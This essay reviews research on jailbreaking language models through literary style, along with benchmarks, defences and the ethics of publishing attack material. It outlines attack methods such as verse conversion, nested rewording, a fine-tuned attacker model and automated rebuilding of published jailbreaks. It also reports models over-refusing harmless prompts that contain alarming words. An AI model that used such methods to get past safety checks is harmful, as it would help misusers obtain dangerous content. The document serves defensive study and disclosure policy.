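If refusal depends heavily on certain words, a model should also refuse harmless requests that contain them. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports a test of this on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with standard safety training. The model resisted 98.67% of 150 harmful prompts, but it also refused 94.67% of 150 harmless prompts written with the same sensitive vocabulary. Testing only the harmful prompts would have made the safety training look nearly perfect.

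Whole phrases can have the same effect. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how models learn to refuse harmless phrases that appear in the harmful requests used in safety training, such as an ordinary way of asking for help. As the researchers reworded these phrases to look less like the training examples, the models refused them less often.

These results suggest that alarming words can be enough to cause refusal, but they do not show that such words are necessary. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tests this by removing trigger words from harmful prompts given to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, which still refused all of them. Vocabulary mattered mainly for harmless prompts, and the model refused 59% of those that sounded alarming.

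This result seems to conflict with the poetry experiment, in which vocabulary made a difference. Differences between the models and their training may fully explain the conflict. Possibly, though, a model can refuse because it detects either the harmful meaning or familiar trigger words. Removing those words from a plain request leaves the meaning easy to detect, but verse may make both harder to detect. That would also explain why no single poetic device was decisive. Researchers could test this by removing trigger words from plain prompts and from poems, giving both to the same model, and comparing how much refusal falls in each case.

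### Styles learned from harmless examples

A style can also become risky because a model has seen it too often in harmless requests. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, studied phrases that specify the form of an answer, such as "create a list of" in "create a list of healthy snacks". They removed such phrases from 2,134 harmful requests and tested both versions on 36 models. The attack success rate was higher with the phrase for 32 of the models.

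Part of that difference may have nothing to do with style. Without its opening phrase, the example is just "healthy snacks", which does not clearly ask for anything. However, Xiao and colleagues found the effect again in a separate test with artificial style phrases.

Their training experiment provides clearer evidence. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on several versions of the same 1,000 harmless instructions and answers. In some versions every instruction asked for a list, in others every instruction asked for a poem, and one version mixed styles. Fine-tuning generally raised the attack success rate, but the rate rose most when the harmful requests asked for the same style as the training examples. For example, a model trained on requests for poems became especially likely to answer harmful requests for poems. The version with mixed styles caused the smallest overall increase.

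This complicates the idea that unfamiliar styles are the dangerous ones, because the model had become more familiar with poems. The risk may depend on how often the model has learned to help and how often to refuse within each style. A style would then be risky if it was rare in safety training, even if it was common elsewhere. Consistent with this, adding just 50 refusal examples in the matching style largely prevented the increase.

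Xiao and colleagues varied the style the user requested for the answer, whereas a converter changes the style of the request. Their results make it plausible that poetry in the training data affects how a model handles a harmful request in verse, but they did not test that directly.

### Why did some smaller models refuse more?

Some smaller models, especially in the GPT-5 family, refused prompts in verse more often than larger ones did. Researchers have suggested that the smaller models may fail to work out the request in a poem, may have been trained on less literary text, or may refuse unusual prompts by default.

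GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure to read Base64 shows that a model can be safe because it doesn't understand a prompt. But a model that doesn't understand a poem should often give a confused or irrelevant answer instead of a refusal, and both count as safe in the success rate. Researchers could separate the two by reading the responses, or by checking whether the model can answer harmless questions in verse. Bisconti and colleagues also point out that model size had no clear effect on the success of the tales. That weakens the explanation somewhat, although a short story may be easier to follow than a poem.

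The suggestion about literary training is a version of mismatched generalisation, in which the larger model was trained on more kinds of writing but its safety training did not expand to match. It is hard to test on closed models because outsiders cannot check how much literary text each one was trained on. It also does not explain why the smaller GPT-OSS and Qwen models did worse on converted verse than the larger ones.

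The tales give some support to the idea that models refuse unusual prompts by default, because the models that refused the tales rarely identified the harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered converted verse unsafely less often than plain prompts. The odd form may have made it more cautious, but it could equally be good at recognising harm in verse. GPT-5 nano refused every hand-written poem but answered many of the tales unsafely, so it can't simply refuse whatever looks unusual. Harmless poems would be a better test of this explanation.

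None of the three reasons explains why the pattern appears in some model families and reverses in others. Xiao and colleagues found no significant correlation between the effect of style phrases on a model's safety and either the model's size or its release date. How each developer trains particular models probably matters more than size, which would also fit the large differences between providers.

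## What do evaluators and developers do with converted prompts?

Some standard safety benchmarks now include reworded requests, and developers use them to train models and filters. Several defences work very well against attacks that resemble their training data. There is little evidence that they also stop attacks written in unfamiliar literary styles, and few tests measure how often they block harmless requests written in those styles.

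### Reworded requests in standard benchmarks

An early benchmark of this kind, *SORRY-Bench* (2024), has 440 unsafe requests and 20 ways of altering them, including slang, role play, translation and ciphers. It tested 56 models on the plain requests but only some of those models on the altered versions, because testing every version takes 9,240 responses per model instead of 440.

Researchers still use these alterations. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of psychologically informed refusals, one model complied with an average of 25.4% of requests across 19 alterations. The rate was 34.7% for Tamil, 21.8% for slang and 16.1% for role play, but only 0.5% for one simple cipher, probably because the model could not decode it. The average depends heavily on which alterations the benchmark includes, and adding more ciphers like this one would make the model look safer.

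MLCommons tested more systems for version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) put 1,200 AILuminate prompts through an attack generator that used techniques such as role play, misdirection and translation. All 39 text systems, which they kept anonymous, scored worse under attack. On a five-grade scale, 29 fell by one grade and six by two.

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades systems relative to a reference system, and the grades are generous. According to its results page, a system can give unsafe responses up to 23.1% of the time and still be graded "Good".

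The judge was also inaccurate. On a set of 921 items altered with the same attacks, it missed 17.1% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. The average reported unsafe rate under attack was about 40%. If the judge made errors at the same rates throughout the benchmark, the true rate was about half that:

(0.399 − 0.297) ÷ (0.829 − 0.297) = 0.19, or 19%

The same correction gives an impossible negative rate for the plain prompts, where the reported rate was only 20%. The judge must therefore have produced fewer false alarms on plain prompts than on attacks, and its errors probably account for some of the reported 20-point increase. Goel and colleagues concede that the judge's accuracy would be unacceptable in a finished benchmark, but argue that it was stable enough to compare systems.

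In February 2026, MLCommons published version 0.7, which has no scores. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that a judge can be accurate overall but handle some types of attack badly, so publishing comparative results could mislead people. They want future versions to report the judge's reliability for each family of attacks. Their classification covers rewording that preserves meaning, but leaves out translation and multi-turn attacks. The contributors include employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Matteo Prandi of DEXAI, who also worked on the poetry study.

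Version 1.0, with its average increase of 7.57 points, followed later in 2026. Few of its alterations are literary, so a good score is weak evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests written in verse.

Other evaluators measure what a jailbreak would cost. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

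### Does EU law require tests of this kind?

Galisai and colleagues argue that low failure rates on benchmarks of plainly worded prompts make models look more robust than they are, and that this matters under the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They add that probably none of the providers they tested performs well enough to guarantee compliance with EU robustness requirements. Their results support the claim about benchmarks much better than the claim about compliance.

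Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should try as hard to get dangerous help from a model as a realistic misuser would, and their safeguards should be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking.

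A realistic misuser could easily use a style converter, so Galisai and colleagues are right that a provider would struggle to meet the Code if its only evidence was a high refusal rate on plain requests. But the Code does not mention verse or any other particular style, and a provider can do serious adversarial testing without literary prompts.

Neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum attack success rate. Under the Code, providers set their own levels of acceptable risk and must justify them, so a 56% rate on one benchmark does not establish a breach.

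The benchmark's categories also fit the Code poorly. The Code uses "harmful manipulation" to mean distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, whereas the benchmark's category of that name includes violent crime and sexual content. The weapons category fits better, but the judges did not test whether an answer would help anyone build a weapon. The results would give a regulator good reason to ask whether a provider had tested unusual styles, but they would not show whether it had broken the rules.

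### Training models on disguised requests

The most direct defence is to add converted prompts to refusal training. Developers usually do this after somebody discovers an attack, which leaves the model exposed in the meantime. Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, tried to generate suitable training data before the attacks appeared. Their method, IMAGINE, generates the data in two stages (steps 1 and 2 below), and a separate round of safety training then uses it (step 3):

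1. They trained a language model on 600 pairs of requests, each with a plain harmful request and a disguised version.
2. From this model they trained six more in turn, each to write disguises unlike the earlier ones while keeping to the topic. They measured likeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
3. They added 3,000 of the resulting requests to published safety data and used preference optimisation to train three small open models to refuse them.

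As a control, they also made 3,000 disguised requests by simple rewriting. They then attacked the trained models with five published methods. One of these, GPTFuzzer, varies hand-written jailbreaks. ReNeLLM is closer to the humanities benchmark because it rewords a request and places it inside another task. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with PKU-SafeRLHF as the published safety data.

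| Model and attack | No extra training | Published safety data | With simple rewrites added | With IMAGINE added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5, GPTFuzzer | 100 | 90 | 92 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1, GPTFuzzer | 76 | 28 | 30 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2, GPTFuzzer | 40 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, ReNeLLM | 100 | 100 | 86 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1, ReNeLLM | 100 | 26 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2, ReNeLLM | 100 | 98 | 100 | 34 |

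IMAGINE stopped GPTFuzzer completely on all three models, even though the training data did not come from that attack. This is good evidence that training on one set of disguises can protect against another. Protection against ReNeLLM was much less consistent. Qwen2.5 still failed 84% of the time, and on two of the three models the elaborate method did little or no better than simple rewriting.

All the published rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per attack. The 95% Wilson interval for a result of 0 in 50 extends to 7%, so "completely" applies only to the prompts tested.

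To check for side effects, Liu and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and report that no score fell by more than 0.1. One of Llama 3.2's scores still fell by 30%, from 0.30 to 0.21. Guessing would give about 0.25, so the exam could not show much about this model either way. Exam questions also look nothing like disguised requests, so a model could keep its score and still refuse every harmless question written in verse.

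Fine-tuning can greatly reduce compliance with reworded requests. In *PsychoSafe*, instructions in the prompt lowered average compliance with these requests from 25.4% to 19.0%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 0.0%. This result needs to be paired with a test on harmless requests reworded in the same way.

### Filters trained on varied examples

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put classifiers around it. Anthropic's researchers described such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow or block. A language model used the rules to write many harmful and harmless examples, and other models translated and reworded the examples to add variety. The researchers then trained one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the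 main model wrote it, so that the system could stop a harmful answer partway through.

In Anthropic's test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In January 2026 Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe that needs little compute screens every exchange using the model's internal signals, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more compute-intensive classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. The company reports that this system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed far less compute.

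Checking the model's answer is a promising defence against style conversion, because usable instructions usually have to be stated clearly, even if the request was disguised as a poem. A filter on the answer may therefore catch a request that the prompt filter missed. This would fail if the answer were also in an obscure style, though such an answer would probably be less useful to the attacker.

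Anthropic built these classifiers mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not protect against all twelve AILuminate hazards, and filtering hate or defamation would require harder judgements about context. The figures come from Anthropic, which sells the protected models, although outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the first version.

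### Restating a request before judging it

If style hides the harm in a request, a defender can try to remove the style first. The simplest method is to convert the request back into plain wording and check whether a model should answer the plain version. At best, this would return the model to its performance on plain prompts, which in the poetry study would lower the average unsafe rate from 43% to 8%.

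*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a failed restatement as a warning sign. One model extracts the parts of a request and how they fit together. A second model rebuilds the request from this information without seeing the original, and a third checks whether anything important is missing or changed. Meanwhile, the system separately checks the original for harmful intent. The main model can start writing at once, but the system withholds its answer until the checks finish.

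With Qwen2.5-72B running the checks, the success rate fell from 29.3% to 10.0% for attacks from one general jailbreak collection, and from 15.2% to 0.1% for attacks that hide a request in computer code. The system wrongly blocked 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of harmless requests chosen because models tend to refuse them. Results were similar with Llama-3.1-70B.

These false alarm rates are low, but verse may be a much harder case. A restatement of the harmless bread verse might be "How do I bake a plain white loaf at home?", which drops the closed shop, the empty bin and the hour to spare. The system will block a great many poems if it treats such losses as suspicious, but if it ignores them, it needs a reliable way to check that the missing part contained nothing harmful. Yin and colleagues designed the comparison to look for losses that matter to a harmful task, and only a test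 on harmless poems could show how well it distinguishes them from harmless losses.

Restating a request can also make answers more helpful. In *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a model restated a sensitive request as a question about the legitimate need that might be behind it, then used the restatement to revise its first answer. If a judge model found the revision more helpful, the researchers kept it and later fine-tuned the model to give that answer to the original request directly. Like OpenAI's newer safety training, this method aims for a safe and useful answer instead of a bare refusal.

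The researchers tested seven open models on 939 prompts from DoNotAnswer, a list of requests that a responsible model should decline, and 3,267 from the English part of LinguaSafe, whose prompts range from harmless to highly harmful. The judge preferred the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's answers 89.7% of the time and the original model's 9.1%. The two Mistral models did not benefit from fine-tuning. In nearly all comparisons, the judge found the new answers no more harmful than the old ones, and an independent safety classifier rated 91.5% to 100% of the new answers safe.

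The same judge model selected the training examples and scored the answers, which could favour the method, but two other judge models agreed with its verdicts. Its agreement with people was only moderate, at 75.5% for helpfulness in a sample of 50 comparisons.

The revision step mattered more than the plain restatement. When Manoranjan and colleagues removed the restated prompt for Qwen3.5 9B, the judge still preferred the new answers on DoNotAnswer about half the time and the old ones only 12% of the time. Without the revision step, it preferred the old answers 75% of the time.

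For the most harmful LinguaSafe prompts, the judge preferred the new answers by 42 points, but for the harmless ones it was evenly split. SHARD may therefore help someone who asks a legitimate question in alarming words, but these results give no reason to expect it to help a poet whose request is harmless from the start. The main tests also did not include prompts converted into literary styles. Assuming good intent could be risky with those, because a disguised harmful request may already look legitimate.

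### Rapid response

A developer may not need to anticipate every style if it can react to a new one quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with a few observed examples of an attack. They used a language model to write many variations of each example, then trained a filter on the variations to block the whole class of attack. They call generating the variations "jailbreak proliferation". It is a form of automated conversion that starts from an attack instead of a plain request.

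Given one example of each attack strategy, their best filter reduced the success rate more than 240-fold on further attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on altered versions of those strategies. A 15-fold reduction would lower a success rate of 60% to 4%. The difference suggests that protection weakens as attacks become less similar to the example, even when they belong to a strategy the examples covered.

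The method also depends on noticing the first attack, which is easier when many people share a jailbreak online than when one person writes a jailbreak as a poem and keeps it private. Researchers disagree about whether developers can fix reported jailbreaks fast enough for the method to work.

### Does protection carry over to new styles?

The GPTFuzzer results show that training on some disguises can protect against others, but the ReNeLLM results show that this protection can be very incomplete. Literary styles may be especially difficult because they differ from each other as well as from plain prose. GPT-5 nano, for example, resisted the hand-written poems much better than the tales, so resistance to one literary form did not guarantee resistance to another. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model's training included verse.

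Xiao and colleagues found that 50 refusal examples in a matching style were enough to prevent most of the harm from fine-tuning on that style. This is encouraging for a developer who knows which style to expect, but the method would be less useful against a converter, because anyone can switch it to another genre by changing its instructions.

The five styles in the humanities benchmark would allow a better test. A researcher could train a model on four of them and test it on the fifth, holding out each style in turn. The researcher would have to remove the fixed analytical tasks, or the model might learn to recognise the task instead of the harm. If the unsafe rate fell as much on the unseen style as on the familiar ones, the model would have learned something more general than a list of genres.

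The same test should include harmless requests in every style, because a model could learn to refuse all verse if every poem in its safety data is harmful. Developers can address this by converting harmless requests with the same converter and training the model to answer them helpfully. This is a realistic concern because ordinary rewording alone led models to refuse between 6% and 18% of harmless prompts they had previously answered.

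Different defences would cause trouble for different people. A poet is most likely to have trouble with a filter that checks prompts, or with a system that flags a prompt when a restatement of it loses something. A translator of extremist propaganda may write a plain request and still set off a filter that checks answers, because a faithful translation contains the offensive material. A historian who asks for a commentary on an old poisoning trial could have trouble with both kinds of defence.

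Averages over ordinary traffic can easily hide these wrongful refusals. Suppose one request in a thousand is in verse and a filter wrongly blocks half of those. The refusal rate over all traffic would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, which most users would never notice, but poets would find the product almost unusable. Even a dedicated test of harmless poems has to be fairly large to rule out a lower rate of wrongful refusals. If a model answers all 100 poems in such a test, the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate still extends to 3.7%.

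## What should be published, and what withheld?

Developers need examples of restyled requests to train their models and test their filters, but an attacker can paste the same examples into a chatbot. Researchers who build a converter therefore have to decide which parts of their work to publish. The Partnership on AI, a multi-stakeholder organisation, treats openness as a spectrum in its guidance on publishing AI research and suggests deciding about each component of a project separately.

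### Six things to release or withhold

A style conversion project produces up to six things its researchers could release. The table shows what each offers a developer defending a model, a scientist trying to replicate the result, and an attacker.

| Material | Defender | Replicating scientist | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding, with success rates | A warning that refusal may fail in this style | A claim to test | The idea that style is worth trying |
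| A harmless illustration | A picture of what restyled requests look like | A clearer idea of what the researchers mean by the style | Little beyond the idea |
| A general description of the method | Enough for a skilled team to build its own converter | Enough for an approximate replication | Enough for a skilled attacker to do the same |
| The converted test set | Prompts for testing and for refusal training | A way to check intent and to repeat the test on other models | Ready-made prompts, but only for the requests in the set |
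| The rewriting instruction | New test prompts, and harmless ones to match | A way to repeat the conversion with other seeds | A way to convert any request |
| A running tool | Less engineering work | Fewer accidental differences in settings | Less need for skill or patience |

A rewriting instruction a few lines long could be more useful to an attacker than a converted test set of thousands of prompts, because it can be applied to any request. The test set covers only the requests its makers chose, and developers can train their models to refuse those exact prompts. For the most serious hazards, however, the test set may be more dangerous, because one prompt that reliably gets help with a weapon could matter more than a general technique that often fails.

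The danger of a working tool depends on what comes with it. A framework that only sends prompts and records answers cannot restyle anything until someone supplies an instruction. If the package includes a tested instruction and a model that will follow it, the user only has to enter a request.

Every such project also collects harmful answers. These need at least as much protection as the prompts, since an attacker who can read the answers does not need a jailbreak.

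### Why the rules for software flaws may not fit

Researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the maker, allow time for a fix and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers had borrowed this practice and its reasoning without checking that the same conditions held.

OpenAI started a debate about publication in February 2019, when it held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics responded with arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that holding it back was futile.

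Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication would help attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether each group would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. For defenders, it also depends on how many more people will start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread.

Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building.

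They argue that AI misuse often resembles the locks because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals once imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a voice they know. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

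That argument applies only in part to style conversion, because the weakness is in the language model, not in society. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter for every user at once. Unlike a software patch, though, a filter or a round of retraining rarely removes the weakness completely. Downloaded models are more like the locks, since the developer cannot change the copies. The poetry study found the same weakness in both kinds of model, so no single rule for publication suits all the models it tested.

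Shevlane and Dafoe left the scientific and economic benefits of openness out of their framework. They offer the framework as one input to a decision about publication, and a paper that slightly helps attackers could still be worth publishing for other reasons.

### The case for publishing

One argument for publishing is that attackers can find the method anyway. Anyone can rewrite a request as a poem, and people were sharing hand-written jailbreaks long before researchers automated the rewriting. If the people likely to misuse the method already know it, publishing it adds little risk.

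Potential attackers differ greatly in ability. Shevlane and Dafoe place those who gain most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A government's hackers may need no help, but many less skilled people might. A ready-made converter extends the zone to anyone who can type a request.

Some researchers also justify publishing by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think this should not count, and suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If five teams each publish because the other four probably will, all five may publish something they would all have preferred to keep private. This reply is convincing while the material is still private, but withholding a working instruction protects nobody once it is public and people have copied it.

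A second argument is that defenders need working examples. Even a few can be enough to retrain a model or build a filter, as the previous section described. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, add that defenders are busy with alerts and incidents, while attackers have a strong incentive to rebuild a promising attack, so published code helps the side that is less likely to write its own. The paper cites a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. That speed is also a reason for caution about publishing.

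Researchers can often help defenders without publishing, by sending the examples to the companies that can act on them. Shevlane and Dafoe consider large technology companies the most likely to make such discoveries themselves, so these companies may not need the help. Private sharing works less well for open-weight models, because anyone can download one, adapt it and build a product on it, and no researcher could contact everyone who does.

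The third argument, replication, is especially strong here because so many doubts about the published results concern the prompts. Outsiders cannot tell whether Icaro Lab selected its 20 hand-written poems from a larger set, or how many of its machine-written poems changed the request. Another group that had the prompts could settle both questions fairly quickly.

Researchers can replicate a study even if its prompts aren't public. A second group can get the prompts under an agreement or write its own converter from the general description. A new converter is in one respect the better test, because a result that still appears cannot depend on the quirks of one instruction. If the result doesn't appear, though, nobody can tell whether the original was wrong or the new converter was worse. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing details that help replication but give an attacker almost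 nothing, such as the judging instruction, the model settings and how often the judges agreed with people.

### The case for holding back

The main worry about releasing a converter is that it removes the need for skill and labour. Writing 1,200 poems by hand would take a person weeks, and many people could not do it at all. Ordinary chatbots are also unreliable for this work. In preliminary tests, *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attack prompts. Releasing a converter with a model that refuses less often would remove that obstacle for everyone.

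Testers need large numbers of prompts much more than most attackers do. An attacker who wants one harmful answer needs only one prompt that works, and hand-written poems seem to work at least as well as converted ones. Automation would mainly help attackers who write poorly, work in a foreign language, or plan to keep trying new versions until one succeeds. The last group is probably the most worrying, because their chances grow with every attempt.

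Another reason for restraint is that repairs are slow. Lent and colleagues point out that no single patch fixes a language model. A weakness may be inherent in how the model works, or fixing it may require retraining that costs too much, and in the meantime a published attack keeps working.

This is a better argument for delay than for permanent secrecy. If researchers waited for a complete repair, they might never publish, and a developer that ignored the problem would face no public pressure to solve it. For example, old copies of downloaded models may never get a repair, but their users could switch to a safer model if they knew about the weakness.

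Researchers who withhold their prompts usually publish the general finding, because they think defenders need nothing more. A developer who reads that verse weakens refusal knows what to test and can build a converter to do it, but so can an attacker with the same skills. The argument therefore works only where defenders are more capable than the attackers secrecy is meant to stop. OpenAI or Google can easily rebuild a converter that a casual misuser could not. A small company that has adapted an open model may be less capable than a competent criminal, and it can do little with the general finding beyond learning that the weakness exists.

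According to Lent and colleagues, most of the computer security field rejects "security through obscurity", or relying on secrecy for protection, because secrets are hard to keep, create a false sense of safety and conflict with scientific transparency. That criticism applies when secrecy is a substitute for repair, but it has less force against withholding a particular set of prompts for some months while developers work on their models.

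### What researchers have released

#### Icaro Lab's poems

Icaro Lab published its success rates and a general account of its method but none of the harmful poems. According to WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), the lab's researchers considered the poems too dangerous to share with the public, and said they were cautious because making them was "probably easier than one might think". Landymore reports in *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release* that co-author Matteo Prandi told The Verge the poems were too dangerous to release, and also something "that almost everybody can do".

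These statements seem to conflict, because withholding something that almost anyone can make protects very little. But a method can be easy to discover, or easy to use once someone else has done the work. Publication adds little to what attackers know in the first case, but a great deal in the second. The hand-written poems may be easy in both ways. Many people could write such a poem, but few would know in advance which poems work on most of 25 models, and anyone could copy one that does.

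The lab's decision is therefore easier to defend for the 20 poems than for the method in general. The poems dealt with severe risks, and the researchers had already tested how well each one worked. Publishing them would have saved an attacker the trial and error.

The lab withheld the harmful poems and instead printed a harmless verse in which a baker guards the secrets of an oven and the reader asks how to make a layered cake. The example shows roughly what the researchers mean by a poetic request, but not how closely the harmful poems kept to the original requests or how clear the request in each one was.

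Withholding the poems and the answers also made the study's most alarming claims hard to check. WIRED opened its report with the claim that a poem could get ChatGPT to help readers build a nuclear bomb. Landymore quoted the start of an answer about plutonium, worded as the introduction to a detailed description of the procedure. Readers cannot tell from either report whether the description was correct or would have helped anyone. A nuclear engineer with access to the full answers could have judged this without the public seeing them.

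#### The humanities benchmark

Galisai and colleagues describe the benchmark as a large dataset of attacks and link its name to a public code repository. They describe the method in general terms, naming and outlining each of the five styles. They do not say in the main text whether the repository contains the converted prompts, the rewriting instructions, the fixed analytical tasks or only supporting code.

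The risk of publishing a repository depends a great deal on what it contains. A complete set of converted prompts would let other researchers measure intent drift and separate the effect of style from that of the added tasks, but it would also give attackers thousands of prompts. A repository with only the scoring code would help neither group much. Readers cannot tell from the link alone what a repository contains. When Lent and colleagues checked the repositories named in published papers, some links were broken and some repositories held only a description.

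#### ADVERSA

Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, built a system in which one language model attacks another over up to ten messages. The system raises the same question about what to release as a style converter does, though it doesn't rewrite a fixed set of seed prompts in a literary style. The attacker is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned so that it rarely refuses to write attacks. It succeeded four times in 15 conversations with three leading models.

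The paper leaves out the prompts that succeeded because the author judged that their exact wording could help attackers more than it would help research. It also leaves out two of the five harmful objectives. Researchers can ask for the full material, and those the author accepts as verified AI safety researchers can get summaries of the two objectives.

But Owiredu-Ashley lists the attacker model among the project's releases. If it is available as announced, anyone who can run it can generate replacements for the missing prompts. The project therefore seems to have withheld the less risky of the two, since developers can train against a fixed set of prompts, but the model can keep producing new ones.

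It is uncertain how much the attacker model would help. It ran on four data-centre processors, which are expensive to buy but can be rented. In early tests it tended to drift from its objective in long conversations, and in the main experiment it declined three times to write an attack. The four successes are also weak evidence of how well the model works, because there was only one conversation for each pairing of objective and target.

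The project's handling of harmful answers looks more careful. Owiredu-Ashley lists conversation logs among the released material but writes that nobody distributed the generated content, so the public logs presumably leave out the harmful answers.

#### The study of 370 requests

Zhou and colleagues released their converted prompts, their code and the label for every response. In their ethics statement, they argue that the release adds no new harmful capability, because the original requests were already public and the tools that reworded them work the same way regardless of content. They also say they propose no new attack and report overall rates instead of usable harmful material.

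The argument about tools is convincing for the translated versions, since anyone can translate a sentence with software. It is weaker for the indirect questions, which came from a language model that the researchers had instructed not to refuse.

The seeds were already public, but that alone does not make the converted prompts harmless. Icaro Lab's machine-written poems also began as public prompts, and they drew far more unsafe responses than the originals. The decision to publish should depend on how much more effective the conversion makes the prompts, and for most of these rewordings the gain was small.

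Releasing the labels along with the prompts lets an attacker pick out the wordings of each request that got an unsafe answer from each model. It also lets other researchers check the judge and recalculate every result, which nobody can do for the poetry study. The release is easier to justify because the models in the study are no longer new. For a current model and a more effective style, researchers could publish the prompts without the labels, or the labels with the prompts replaced by numbers.

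#### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft has made PyRIT open source. It is a working tool, but much of its code is general-purpose, and a tester still has to choose the requests and write the rewriting instruction if the style is unusual.

Owiredu-Ashley, working without institutional funding or computing support, built on PyRIT's way of managing conversations. This let a small project start from software that a large company had already written and tested. Attackers can save the same work, but someone who wants a single harmful answer has little use for a system that manages thousands of prompts. General-purpose software like this is therefore one of the safer things to release, as long as it doesn't come with a collection of effective attacks.

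### Does withholding code still protect anything?

Withholding code protects people only if rebuilding it takes skill and time. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how long rebuilding takes when AI agents do the work in *Jailbreak Foundry*. In their system, one agent reads a paper about a jailbreak and writes a plan, a second turns the plan into a program, and a third checks the program against the plan. All three ran on commercial language models. The system rebuilt 30 published attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each.

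On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than those in the original papers. Individual rates differed more, typically by 5.7 points, and ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above it.

The agents could consult the original researchers' published code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for each of the other eight. The rebuilt versions of those eight averaged about 86%, against 90% in the papers, so the lack of code made little difference.

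Code mattered more in a direct comparison by Fang and colleagues, who rebuilt five attacks with and without their official code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% from the papers' text alone. The benefit ranged from about 5 percentage points for the simplest attacks to 49 for one that needed an elaborate procedure around the prompts. Fang and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to small details that papers leave out, such as default settings.

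A one-pass style converter is among the simplest attacks because it needs only a language model and a fixed instruction. If the paper includes that instruction, withholding the program that sends it to the model would protect very little.

The experiment is good evidence that withholding code is not a reliable safeguard, but weak evidence about withholding the instruction. Fang and colleagues told the planning agent to copy prompt templates word for word from each paper, so the agents often had the essential text. A model that had only a general description might write an equally good instruction at once, or it might need many attempts. Researchers could test this by removing the templates from the papers before the agents read them and comparing the success rates.

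In the same project, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks against ten models with one judge. The average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on the newer GPT-5.1. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, but one worked 94% of the time. Many of the original researchers had tested their attacks on GPT-4o, which may explain some of the difference. Attack material probably becomes less dangerous as developers replace their models, but some attacks still work well enough that researchers should retest old material before releasing it.

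Fang and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that their system could make misuse easier, and they call for responsible release practices without naming any. Their code is public. It helps developers test their models against each new attack faster, but it also helps anyone else turn a paper into a working attack faster.

### How often researchers explain their choices

Most researchers in neighbouring fields do not discuss these decisions in print. In a 2025 survey in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language technology. Of these, 41 did not discuss ethics. Only 37% mentioned possible misuse of the work, and none stated that the researchers had privately warned a developer before publication.

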